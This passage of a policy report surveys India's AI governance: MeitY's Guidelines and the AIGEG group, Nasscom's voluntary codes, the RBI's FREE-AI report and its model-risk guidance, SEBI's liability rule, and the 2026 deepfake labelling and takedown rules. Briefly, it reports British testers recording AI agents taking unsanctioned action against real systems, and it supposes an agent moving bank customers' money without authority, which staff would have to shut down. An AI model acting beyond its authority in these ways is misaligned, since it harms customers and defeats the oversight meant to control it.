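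MeitY created the group on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The IT minister chairs it, and the scientific adviser is an ordinary member. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* lists the other members as the junior IT minister, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, four senior civil servants and a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat.

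The arrangement leaves out the home ministry, the foreign ministry and all the regulators. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the regulators' absence raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The regulators' omission is serious because the Guidelines depend on them to govern AI in their own sectors.

AIGEG also has economic tasks that the committee had not proposed. It must plan the deployment of AI over ten years, assess the effect on jobs, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether India has the data, skills and laws for each use and whether workers can adjust. The group's terms of reference give it no power to stop a company from releasing a product, even if it has classed that use of AI as "defer".

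MeitY announced the Technology and Policy Expert Committee on 18 April, with members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The ministry's top civil servant chairs it, so MeitY leads both the group that makes policy and the group that advises it. Before the end of April, officials expected AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026).

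### The action plan by December 2026

The committee divided its plan into short, medium and long-term steps without giving dates. The table compares the main steps with what the government had done. It draws on the Press Information Bureau's 15 February government summary *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) and two later reports, ProKerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

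| Stage | Planned step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Short | AI Governance Group | Created in April 2026 as AIGEG |
| Short | Expert committee | Created in April 2026 |
| Short | Risk classification for India | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| Short | Circular explaining which laws apply to AI | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| Medium | National incident database | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
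| Medium | Changes to existing laws | MeitY had amended the 2021 platform rules to cover AI-made content by February 2026 |
| Medium | Regulatory sandboxes | A government workshop was still discussing requirements in October 2026 |
| Long | New laws for emerging risks | The minister promised a consultation paper in October 2026; it was late on 6 December |

The government set up the new bodies fairly quickly, within six months. It then moved on to new legislation, a long-term step, while sandboxes were still under discussion. The committee had expected voluntary measures and incident reports to provide the evidence for binding rules, but by October 2026 the government was no longer waiting for that process to finish.

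### The IndiaAI Mission

India's spending on AI helps explain the Guidelines. On 7 March 2024, six days after the first advisory, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, over five years. The mission is meant to give Indian researchers and companies the computing power, data and trained staff that they could not easily afford themselves.

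By the end of August 2025 the Mission was offering 38,231 subsidised graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The government's February 2026 summary put the figure at "over 38,000", with a target of 100,000, so the number had barely changed. AIKosh, the Mission's online library, grew much faster, from 1,500 datasets to more than 9,500 and from 217 models to 273. Those counts include anything from a small specialised tool to a large language model, so they are a poor measure of quality.

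The Mission also pays up to a quarter of the computing costs of companies building Indian foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. It chose four start-ups in the first phase. Forty per cent of the support is a grant and 60 per cent is in exchange for equity. MeitY therefore leads on regulating AI while also promoting these companies, in which the state has a financial interest. This conflict of interest may not matter much for small models, but would matter more if one of the companies built a dangerous one.

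### The argument for development first

The Guidelines' case for encouraging AI adoption now and regulating as evidence accumulates has four premises: wide use of AI will bring large gains, early rules burden young firms most, existing laws cover most of the harms, and the government can add rules later if needed. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, presented a version of this argument at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. He described India's "AI for All" philosophy as a way to grow without stifling innovation, while also calling for human oversight, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026).

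The gains are plausible. A voice assistant in a local language could help a farmer who cannot read, and software that reads scans could help a district with no radiologist. But the committee blamed slow adoption in farming, health and education on poor infrastructure and lack of resources, not on safety rules. This is a good argument for subsidised computing and a much weaker one for lighter regulation as a way to speed up adoption.

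The worry that regulation would burden young firms, which founders raised in March 2024, is reasonable. But a law can exempt small firms, as India's 2021 rules already do from their heaviest duties. A rule set at California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have applied to no developer headquartered in India as of July 2026. The worry is therefore a reason to avoid broad rules, but it has little bearing on narrow rules for frontier models.

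Unclear law also puts small firms at a disadvantage. The Internet Governance Project expected contracts between developers and their customers to settle many questions of liability. That may work for two large companies, but a start-up that depends on a foreign model has little power to negotiate, and a patient or job applicant harmed by its product is not a party to the contract.

The committee wrote that existing laws can address "many" risks, which may not mean most, so the claim is too weak to support the argument. For discrimination by hiring software, the committee's annex lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages, and crimes against Dalits and tribal communities. These laws would give little help to a Muslim applicant whom the software rejected because of religion.

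Some of the laws were also not yet in operation. The rules needed to apply the data protection Act came out eight days after the Guidelines, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The best defence of the committee's position is that Parliament can repair each gap with a specific amendment, and that a general AI law would need enforcement by the same overstretched regulators. This defence is persuasive for hiring or lending, but not for a model's dangerous capabilities, because the laws in the annex mostly apply to particular uses or to harm already done.

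Whether the government can wait to make a rule depends on the type of rule. MeitY can change the safe harbour's conditions within months, but a new statute takes much longer. Parliament passed the data protection Act in August 2023, and most of its duties do not take effect until May 2027. If the government waited until it was sure a dangerous model existed and then followed the same timetable, most of the new law's duties would take effect almost four years late.

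### Waiting for evidence of harm

The committee wanted a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". This works well for common, limited harms. If lenders' software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, regulators can count the cases, find the cause and correct it. The approach works badly for rare, enormous harms such as an AI-assisted epidemic, because an incident database would contain no evidence of the epidemic until it had begun, which would be too late to prevent it.

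Defenders of the Guidelines can reply that laboratory tests, near misses and incidents abroad are evidence too, as well as disasters in India. The committee recommended studying future risks and running simulations. It also advised regulators to give priority to a "threat to life", which allows them to act before anyone dies. This answers the objection in principle, but foreign developers hold the results of the most important tests and have no duty under the Guidelines to share them with India.

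A stronger reply is that an Indian law would have done little to prevent such a catastrophe, because foreign companies build the models most likely to cause one. On this view, India would bear the full burden of strict rules and gain almost no protection.

The point about prevention is largely right, but the point about cost is not, because requiring the few foreign companies with frontier models to share their safety test results before selling in India would cost Indian start-ups almost nothing. The requirement would give the government some warning, even if it could not stop a release in California or Beijing. A company might refuse and withhold its model, which would hurt Indian users, though India's size makes that less likely than for a smaller country. The development argument is a fair case for delaying most rules about everyday uses of AI, but not this requirement.

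## Industry codes and financial regulators in India

MeitY's Guidelines relied on voluntary codes to fill many gaps in the law and left most uses of AI to sector regulators. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade association, had already published two AI codes by the end of 2024. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), had also already published the report on AI in finance from which MeitY's committee took its seven principles.

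### Nasscom's codes

Nasscom issued guidelines for generative AI on 6 June 2023, according to Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*. They set out obligations for researchers, developers and users, and listed misinformation, intellectual property infringement and loss of privacy among the harms to prevent. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) questioned how companies would put them into practice, "if at all".

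Nasscom's *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (2024) is more practical, with separate guides for models that classify or predict, models that generate content, and applications built on either. Each guide covers a product from conception to maintenance after release.

A developer who followed the guide for generative models would keep sexual images of children out of the training data, along with information on making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before release, the developer would try to make the model misbehave (red teaming), record the results, and build in a kill switch or equivalent. The developer might release the model to a small group of users first, and would keep a plan for withdrawing it if something went wrong. The guide goes further on weapons than MeitY's Guidelines, which do not list chemical or biological weapons among the risks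 of AI.

But Nasscom did not turn this advice into commitments. It told developers not to read any item in "an absolute or rigid manner", and wrote that the playbook was not an "accountability framework" for deciding who is responsible for what. It also defined a developer as a "natural person", so the advice formally addresses engineers rather than the companies that decide when to release a model. Nasscom advised developers to keep their red-teaming results for internal assessors or external auditors but set no pass mark, so a company could follow the advice, find a serious weakness and still release the model.

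The playbook also contains limited evidence of Indian developers' own practice. Nasscom cited the terms of two Indian model developers, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, as examples of guidance on safe use, alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Such terms prohibit certain uses of a model but do not show what it would do for a customer who ignored them. Nasscom recommended tools and templates from foreign organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, for testing and documenting generative models. It gave no example of an Indian developer publishing safety test results or a policy on dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence that none did so, because Nasscom was writing a manual, not surveying the industry.

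### Whether companies follow voluntary advice

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from Nasscom's own surveys of executives. Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023) describes its findings from 535 executives as the industry's "beliefs and perceptions". Nasscom surveyed 574 executives for the next edition, released in January 2026. The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* reports that 30 per cent of businesses had "mature" practices. The share was 46 per cent among large companies but only 16 per cent among start-ups. Finance had the highest share of any sector, at 35 per cent.

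The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) describes a survey of 612 banks and other financial firms that the RBI supervises, which together held close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. Between February and May 2025, the RBI asked them about specific controls rather than whether they were responsible, which executives have an obvious reason to claim. Only 127 of the firms, about 21 per cent, were using or developing AI.

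Few of those 127 firms had the controls that Nasscom's "mature" label might suggest. Thirty-five per cent checked their models for bias, but only during development. Twenty-eight per cent had a person reviewing the system's decisions, 18 per cent kept audit logs, and 14 per cent ran regular audits. The two surveys asked different questions of different firms, so their figures are not directly comparable. The RBI's figures are more believable because a bank that exaggerates to its supervisor risks an inspection.

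Most of the lenders used simple models, often for tasks such as answering customers' questions, where an error usually does limited harm. But nearly 14 per cent of the 583 applications they reported were for deciding who gets credit, which the RBI's committee classed as high-risk. The lenders already had to follow the RBI's general rules on technology and lending, but the RBI had no detailed rules for AI. The results therefore give a fair picture of what companies do about AI risk when no rule specifically requires them to act.

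In a second, more detailed survey of 76 firms, 85 per cent of respondents wanted a regulatory framework for AI. They wanted guidance on issues such as bias, privacy and the use of outside language models. Companies may prefer a clear rule to a voluntary code when they are unsure what their supervisor will later punish.

Neither the RBI nor Nasscom was examining whether frontier developers keep their promises. Those promises are harder to check because they often concern tests that only the developer can run.

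### The case for self-regulation

The most developed Indian argument for voluntary codes is a 2025 paper by Amlan Mohanty for the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Mohanty, a lawyer, interviewed more than a dozen experts for the paper. He formerly ran Google's public policy work in India and sat on the committee that wrote MeitY's Guidelines. He disclosed that he advises organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings.

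Mohanty argues that companies understand their technology better than officials do and can change a code faster than Parliament can amend a law. He adds that voluntary codes give officials evidence about where the market fails and let regulators concentrate on serious risks. He regards self-regulation as a complete approach to reducing risk, not just a step toward binding law.

Mohanty attaches demanding conditions to self-regulation. He argues that the government should start the process, help draft the codes, settle disputes between companies and endorse the result, because companies content with the status quo have little reason to act without a signal from officials. He also writes that self-regulation is "unlikely to work" without market incentives, and suggests making voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts, IndiaAI Mission grants or access to regulatory sandboxes. His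 proposed measures for showing compliance, such as transparency reports, are much the same as those in MeitY's Guidelines.

These conditions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with his definition of self-regulation, under which companies must be free to join without coercion. If IndiaAI grants and subsidised computing were conditional on joining a code, a start-up that relied on them would have little choice but to join, while a large foreign developer could ignore the code. The incentive would therefore work best on small Indian companies and worst on the companies with the most dangerous models.

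Mohanty also reports a "tacit understanding" that the government will introduce binding rules if voluntary efforts fail. If so, the threat of law is part of the pressure to comply. The civil society experts he interviewed doubted that codes would change harmful behaviour without accountability, and many wanted binding rules alongside the codes. His interviewees disagreed about whether codes should cover high-risk uses. Some wanted to try them on low-risk uses first, while others argued that companies have more reputation to lose when the risks are high.

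Mohanty himself sees limits to self-regulation for the gravest risks. He thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "will likely require binding rules". He would hold off on regulating superintelligence because he found the risk unclear and saw no tangible evidence of harm. His case for waiting has looked weaker since July 2026, when British testers recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems. Those agents were not superintelligent, but their conduct is some evidence of how more capable systems might behave.

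### The Reserve Bank's FREE-AI report

The RBI set up its committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI) in December 2024 and published the report in August 2025. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, led the eight-member committee, which included employees of HDFC Bank and Microsoft India. *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (Gandhi, 2026) lists four of the eight as members of MeitY's committee too. One of them, the MeitY official Abhishek Singh, had also written the foreword to Nasscom's playbook. Because so few people wrote so much of India's AI policy, the close resemblance between these documents is weak evidence of wide agreement.

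The Reserve Bank of India committee made 26 recommendations, half to encourage innovation and half to reduce risk. It wanted lenders to remain liable for any loss their AI causes customers. But it said supervisors should normally give a lender that had followed the recommended safeguards a chance to correct a first failure before taking full action against it. Repeated breaches or gross negligence would end this leniency. The committee worried that punishing every error would stifle innovation and discourage firms from adopting AI.

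The committee also proposed lighter compliance for AI that brings poorer people into the financial system, for example through loans under 100,000 rupees. A model can use utility bills or phone use to assess a street trader with no credit history, whom a conventional check might reject. The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, made a similar case for AI lending in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. But first-time borrowers are also the least able to challenge a wrong decision. The committee acknowledged this risk and wanted decisions on such loans to remain explainable enough to reveal discrimination.

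### From recommendation to supervisory guidance

The committee's fourteenth recommendation was that every lender should have an AI policy approved by its board. The committee warned that without one, teams in a bank may each decide what risk is acceptable, and the directors may not know. The policy would sort uses of AI by risk. Summarising documents might be low-risk, a customer chatbot medium-risk, and loan decisions high-risk.

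In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) took up the idea in its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*. It expected boards to approve a framework for managing every model that affects business decisions, including AI models and even some spreadsheets. The table compares the draft with the committee's recommendations.

| Subject | Committee, August 2025 | RBI draft, June 2026 |
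|---|---|---|
| Board approval | An AI policy | A framework for all models; the board's risk committee also approves each high-risk model |
| Inventory | All AI systems, updated every six months and open to supervisors | All models, kept up to date; retired models stay on the list for at least ten years |
| Red teaming | At least every six months for medium- and high-risk uses | Red teaming or similar tests, particularly for models that deal with customers or generate content; no set interval |
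| Human control | Human oversight, especially for medium- and high-risk uses | Oversight of AI models, with means to override or shut them down |
| Outside audit | For high-risk or complex uses | Not required; the lender arranges independent validation of all models |
| Incidents | Reports to regulators | Reports of breaches to the board's risk committee |
| Public disclosure | In annual reports and on websites | No general disclosure; customers must learn that they are dealing with AI |

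The RBI kept or strengthened most of the controls inside a lender but left out the measures that would routinely give outsiders information. This may matter little to the RBI, which can inspect a bank whenever it chooses, but it matters more to customers and researchers. It also affects MeitY's proposed incident database, which would depend on sector regulators collecting reports.

EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the RBI issued the guidance on 3 December 2026 and that it calls for board-approved frameworks and independent validation of models from outside providers. The committee's recommendation became official guidance in less than sixteen months.

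It is harder to say whether it has become an enforceable duty. Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) described the June draft as rules "requiring" banks to act. But the draft nearly always used "should", said the RBI's binding Directions would prevail wherever the two conflicted, and left open the possibility of further requirements for AI. The RBI used stronger language in a separate draft on credit models, which said lenders "shall" have a board-approved policy, according to PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit*.

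In practice the difference may be small, because a bank depends on the RBI for its licence and few boards would want to explain to an inspector why they had ignored its guidance. Mohanty likewise argues that voluntary standards carry more weight when they come from the RBI than from a body with less power to make rules. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body that Nasscom founded, concluded in its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that "the era of informal AI adoption is over."

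### A bank that buys a foreign model

Suppose a bank in Jaipur wants to use a foreign company's language model to assess loans to small businesses. Under the June draft, the bank would first examine the developer's credibility, the model's limits and the quality of its data. People independent of the team that wanted the model would then validate it, even if the developer already had a third-party certificate. The bank's contract would provide access to basic technical documents and give both the bank and the RBI a right to audit. Because lending decisions matter so much to customers, the model would probably count as high-risk, and the board's risk committee would have to approve it.

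If the developer refused to disclose enough, the bank would have to reduce the risk another way, perhaps by using the model only to summarise applications. It would also have to watch for changes in the model's behaviour whenever the developer updated it. The Reserve Bank of India explicitly included "frontier AI models" in this part of the draft, so the guidance gives Indian banks a reason to ask foreign developers for information that MeitY's Guidelines do not require those developers to share.

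The main weakness is that banks may struggle to judge the answers. A large bank can test whether a model treats similar borrowers alike, but it cannot examine how a model works internally if it runs on the developer's servers. A small cooperative bank may have no one who can run even that test. The FREE-AI committee suggested that industry bodies write template policies for such lenders, which would reduce their paperwork but would not help them test models.

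### The securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stockbrokers and investment funds. In February 2025 it amended its regulations to make the firms it supervises solely responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them, according to Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The amendment is binding law, and it came six months before the RBI's committee published its report.

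SEBI's rule is simpler than the graded liability in MeitY's Guidelines, which would divide responsibility between the developer and the firm using the model. An investor who loses money because of a broker's faulty AI tool knows which firm to pursue, and the broker cannot blame its supplier. But the rule places no duty on the developer, who may be the only one able to fix the fault.

Later in 2025, SEBI proposed more detailed requirements, including disclosure to clients, controls on bias, independent audits and regular reports to SEBI on accuracy. Tools that do not directly affect clients, such as those for internal compliance, would face lighter rules. The proposals on audits and accuracy reports would give outsiders more information than the RBI's June draft.

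### Which risks codes and financial rules can reach

A voluntary code works best when the company that could prevent a failure is also harmed by it. A bank whose chatbot gives customers the wrong balance will soon lose business, so it has good reason to follow Nasscom's advice on testing. Companies notice such errors. In Nasscom's latest survey, 56 per cent of respondents had experienced hallucinations, or false output from a model, according to Analytics India Magazine.

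Unfair lending is different because the harm falls on the rejected applicant, who may never learn the reason. Only a tenth of the AI-using firms in the RBI's survey had procedures for reducing bias. A financial regulator can demand records, compare how a lender treats different groups and order it to change, which an industry code cannot do. For fraud, the RBI can make banks check suspicious payments more carefully, but criminals who clone customers' voices are outside the reach of both industry codes and bank licensing.

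Help with weapons is even harder for these codes and regulators to prevent. Nasscom's advice to remove dangerous information from training data is good, but one developer who ignores it and releases an open-weight model can undo much of the benefit of others following it. The RBI's guidance would not catch such a model either, because the bank in Jaipur would be checking whether it assesses loans accurately and fairly. A model could pass that check and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

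The kill switches in the RBI's draft would protect against loss of control inside a bank. If an AI agent started moving customers' money without authority, staff could shut it down, but not the same model running in another company's systems or on the developer's servers. A bank could use its audit rights to ask how the developer contains its models, but the developer might reasonably reply that the question is unrelated to lending.

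## India's binding rules on synthetic media

India chose binding rules for one AI harm (deceptive images, audio and video) while it was still finishing the voluntary Guidelines. MeitY published draft amendments to the 2021 platform rules on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November, the day after it released the Guidelines, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns*. MeitY published the final *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. MeitY made these rules under the IT Act, so they bind platforms in a way that its March 2024 advisory, which also called for labels, did not.

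### The definition and its exemptions

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". A cloned recording of a minister's voice meets this definition, but a cartoon of the minister does not. The definition does not depend on AI, as Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* points out, so a convincing forgery made with ordinary editing software also counts.

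The definition of synthetic media does not cover text. A chatbot's written answer about a politician, like the one that started the Gemini row, therefore needs no label, although platforms must still remove unlawful text.

MeitY exempted routine or good-faith editing that does not change the meaning of the original, such as colour correction or noise reduction. It also exempted documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, unless the result is a false document. Work that only improves accessibility or clarity, such as translation, is exempt too. Satire is not exempt, so a realistic parody of the prime minister would need a label, and a platform might have to block it if viewers could mistake it for real.

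### Duties of AI tools and large platforms

A service that lets people make or share synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them from using it to break the law. The rules specifically prohibit sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, material about making or obtaining explosives or arms, and depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive.

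All other synthetic media must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start of an audio recording. The service must also embed permanent metadata "to the extent technically feasible", including a unique identifier for the tool that made the file. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata. Identifying the tool is less intrusive than identifying whoever altered the content, which the March 2024 advisory called for.

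Before publishing a user's material, social media companies above the 2021 rules' five-million-user threshold must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with automated tools or similar measures, and label the material if either the user or the check confirms that it is. A company that knowingly allows synthetic media that breaks the rules has failed in its due diligence.

The duties on AI tools have a weak legal foundation because they apply only to intermediaries, and the developer of an image generator or chatbot may not count as one.

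### What changed from the October draft

The draft covered "any information" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", according to the Indian intellectual property consultancy IIPRD. Taken literally, that definition could have included a typed letter. MeitY narrowed it to realistic audio and visual material and added the exemptions.

The draft also required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image's surface or be present during the first 10 per cent of a recording, according to Conventus Law's *The New Digital Frontier*. A ten-minute podcast might have needed a disclosure throughout its first minute. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that MeitY replaced the figure with the word "prominently".

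The final rules are stricter than the draft in two respects. The draft required a label or metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment*, while the final text requires both where feasible. MeitY also added much shorter deadlines for removing all unlawful content, not only synthetic media, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synthetic Information Related Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines* (2026).

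The official notification gives no reasons for these changes, so it is hard to credit them to particular critics. The narrower definition and the flexible label plainly made compliance easier for companies. Civil society groups gained less. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence of abuses, sent its comments on the last day of the consultation, but the draft did not include the deadlines, so no one could comment on them. The final text also seems rushed. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, fixed two passages that had cited India's code of criminal procedure without its penal code.

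### A fabricated video of a candidate

Suppose that a week before a state election, a campaign worker in Lucknow uses an AI app to make a video in which a rival candidate appears to take a bribe, then uploads it to a social network with 200 million Indian users.

The app should have refused to make the video, because the video shows a real person doing something she did not do and is likely to deceive. If the worker instead ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no service was involved at this stage, so nobody had a duty to stop him.

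Before publishing the video, the network must ask the worker whether it is synthetic. He says no, and the network must then check his answer. If its software finds no metadata and misses the forgery, the network has probably still complied, because the rules require only reasonable and proportionate checks.

What happens next depends on who complains. The table combines the deadlines in the official text with those in the government summary on Vikaspedia.

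| Who contacts the network | Old deadline | New deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate, reporting impersonation at 9 am | 24 hours | 2 hours | 11 am |
| A court or an authorised official, at 10 am | 36 hours | 3 hours | 1 pm |
| A voter, reporting at 9 am that the video is false | 72 hours | 36 hours | 9 pm the next day |
| A user whose lawful post the network removed by mistake | 15 days | 7 days | A week later |

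The three-hour deadline is therefore real, but a candidate who complains directly can get the video removed sooner than a court can. A police notice must come from an officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher who has written authority to send it.

If a large network removes the video after an official notice, Rule 4(4) also requires it to use automated tools or similar measures to find and block "exactly identical" material. The old rule required large platforms only to "endeavour" to do this. The duty does not apply if the network acted solely on the candidate's complaint, and it does not cover cropped or re-edited copies.

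The network may also suspend the worker's account. It must preserve the evidence and, where the law allows, may tell the candidate who the worker is.

If the network misses a deadline, it faces no fixed fine but can lose its safe harbour, and the candidate could then sue both the network and the worker. The short deadlines make sense in this example because a video left up for 36 hours could reach most of the voters before anyone removed it. Officials give the same reason for the change, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*.

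### Over-removal

The same deadlines are much harder to defend when a post might be satire or ordinary political criticism. Singh notes that platforms have little time for human review and may rely on software that cannot tell a deepfake from a parody. The rules also favour removal, because a platform risks its safe harbour if it leaves up an unlawful post, and a new clause states that it keeps that protection when it removes material in compliance with the rules.

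More officials can also now trigger the deadline for removing content. Until 2023, only courts and two ministries could order removals, on narrow grounds such as national security (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*). Since then, state and federal agencies, including the police, have been able to send notices about content that breaks any law, and since 2024 they have sent them through a government website called Sahyog. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026, 82 per cent of them from state authorities.

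Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more legal requests. One viral clip can have thousands of copies, so the total does not prove that Meta removed lawful speech. It also doesn't measure how many deepfakes Meta caught, because Rule 4(4) applies to copies of any content removed after an official notice, whether or not AI was used to make it.

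Individual cases are better evidence of over-removal. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta blocked posts by the youth wing of the Congress party, India's main opposition, including birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the party's leader. The group argues in its court petition that the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. Instagram, which Meta owns, also restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October and blocked two videos about Supreme Court proceedings by the legal news site LiveLaw (2026).

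None of these posts sounds like an exact copy of something unlawful. If the petition is accurate, Meta's system went further than the rule required, and the company deserves part of the blame. But the government gave Meta strong reasons to remove some people's posts too readily and to hesitate before removing others'. Congress had to go to court over its posts. After Meta briefly removed one of Modi's videos, a parliamentary committee warned in August 2026 that the company could lose its safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

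### The court challenges and the government's defence

LiveLaw and the Congress youth wing have both asked the Delhi High Court to strike down Rule 4(4). On 19 November, the court issued notice on LiveLaw's petition, which requires the other side to respond. Meta opposed the youth wing's petition on 3 December. Its lawyer argued that the challenge to the law was a matter for the central government, not Meta (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The court adjourned the case until 18 January.

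The Supreme Court's 2015 *Shreya Singhal* judgment helps the challengers. As Sinha recalls, the judges upheld the IT Act's main blocking power because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for the speaker to be heard. When a filter blocks a post, the person who posted it gets neither. One argument for filters is that an identical copy of an unlawful video is usually unlawful too, but a journalist may post the same clip to show that it is fake.

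In response to concerns about speech, the government says it has already strengthened the safeguards. MeitY amended the rules on takedown notices in October 2025 to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", according to the government's Digital India site. Official notices must now give reasons. Platforms must also involve humans in overseeing their automated tools and review the tools for accuracy and bias.

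These safeguards are worth having, but users cannot easily tell whether anyone follows them. According to the petition, Meta's notices to the Congress youth wing mentioned an automated system and legal requirements, but no court order or government direction. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that officials did not answer a freedom of information request about Sahyog notices, and that only one police station responded to similar questions sent to the Delhi police.

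### Do the labels work?

Anyone can crop a visible label out of an image or cut a spoken warning from a recording. NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* presents permanent metadata as the remedy, since it stays in the file when people share it, but a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it. Platforms must not help users strip labels, but this rule doesn't cover software that users run themselves.

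Detection software is the other defence. Responding to doubts about feasibility, a ministry official said that large platforms already have such tools, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The government has also introduced its own, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The existence of these tools does not show how many forgeries they miss. Labelling is likely to work better on honest users than on people who set out to deceive, and if viewers come to expect labels, an unlabelled forgery may look more convincing.

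Google received official requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the first half of 2026, its highest total ever, but neither this figure nor Meta's measures how much synthetic media is labelled or how often users declare it truthfully. Although there is plenty of evidence that platforms remove more content than before, there is almost no evidence that viewers are better at recognising fakes.

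### Why deepfakes got binding rules first

In its February 2026 summary of the Guidelines, MeitY acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and described the platform rules as the "enforcement backbone" for AI harms. The lack of enforceability is a good argument for binding rules in general, but it would apply equally to biased hiring software, so it does not explain why India regulated deepfakes first.

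Deepfakes drew binding rules partly because everyone can see them, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The person who posts the video, the victim and the voters are also often all in India. Politicians are victims too, and few officials needed persuading that deepfakes were a problem. IIPRD mentions fabricated videos involving Amit Shah, the home minister.

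The existing platform law probably mattered more. Cloning a daughter's voice for a fraudulent phone call causes harm that is just as domestic and easy to understand, but the February rules do little about it because there is no public post for a platform to label or remove. MeitY could use the safe harbour to regulate social media, and it went from a draft to rules in force in less than four months. It has no similar leverage over a company that sells hiring software or a foreign developer that trains a frontier model.

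MeitY applied the three-hour deadline to all unlawful content, which concern about deepfakes does not explain. The ministry more likely wanted faster control over online speech, and its motives for the March 2024 advisory were similarly mixed. The labelling rules are a reasonable but unproven response to a real AI problem. The deadline changes India's law on online speech generally, and the government should have consulted on it separately.

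The rules also do little about more dangerous uses of AI. Their ban on material about making explosives or arms covers a realistic synthetic video of someone building a bomb, but not a chatbot's written instructions, which would be more useful to an attacker.

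## India's move towards an AI law in 2026

MeitY regulated deepfakes in February 2026 without a new Act of Parliament, and at the time the government saw no need for an AI law. By October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted one. As of 6 December, the government had still not published the consultation paper that was supposed to precede the law.

### The change of position

On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a new "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector, "at this stage". He was repeating a finding in MeitY's Guidelines. His answer appears in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). That title is hard to defend because the Guidelines have no legal force, so a hospital could use a risky diagnostic model unless an existing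 law or regulator stopped it. Prasada acknowledged that the Guidelines introduced no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, also preferred to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. On 20 January he said that India "may need an Act" in future but that existing laws were adequate for now, as LexisNexis (2026) reports.

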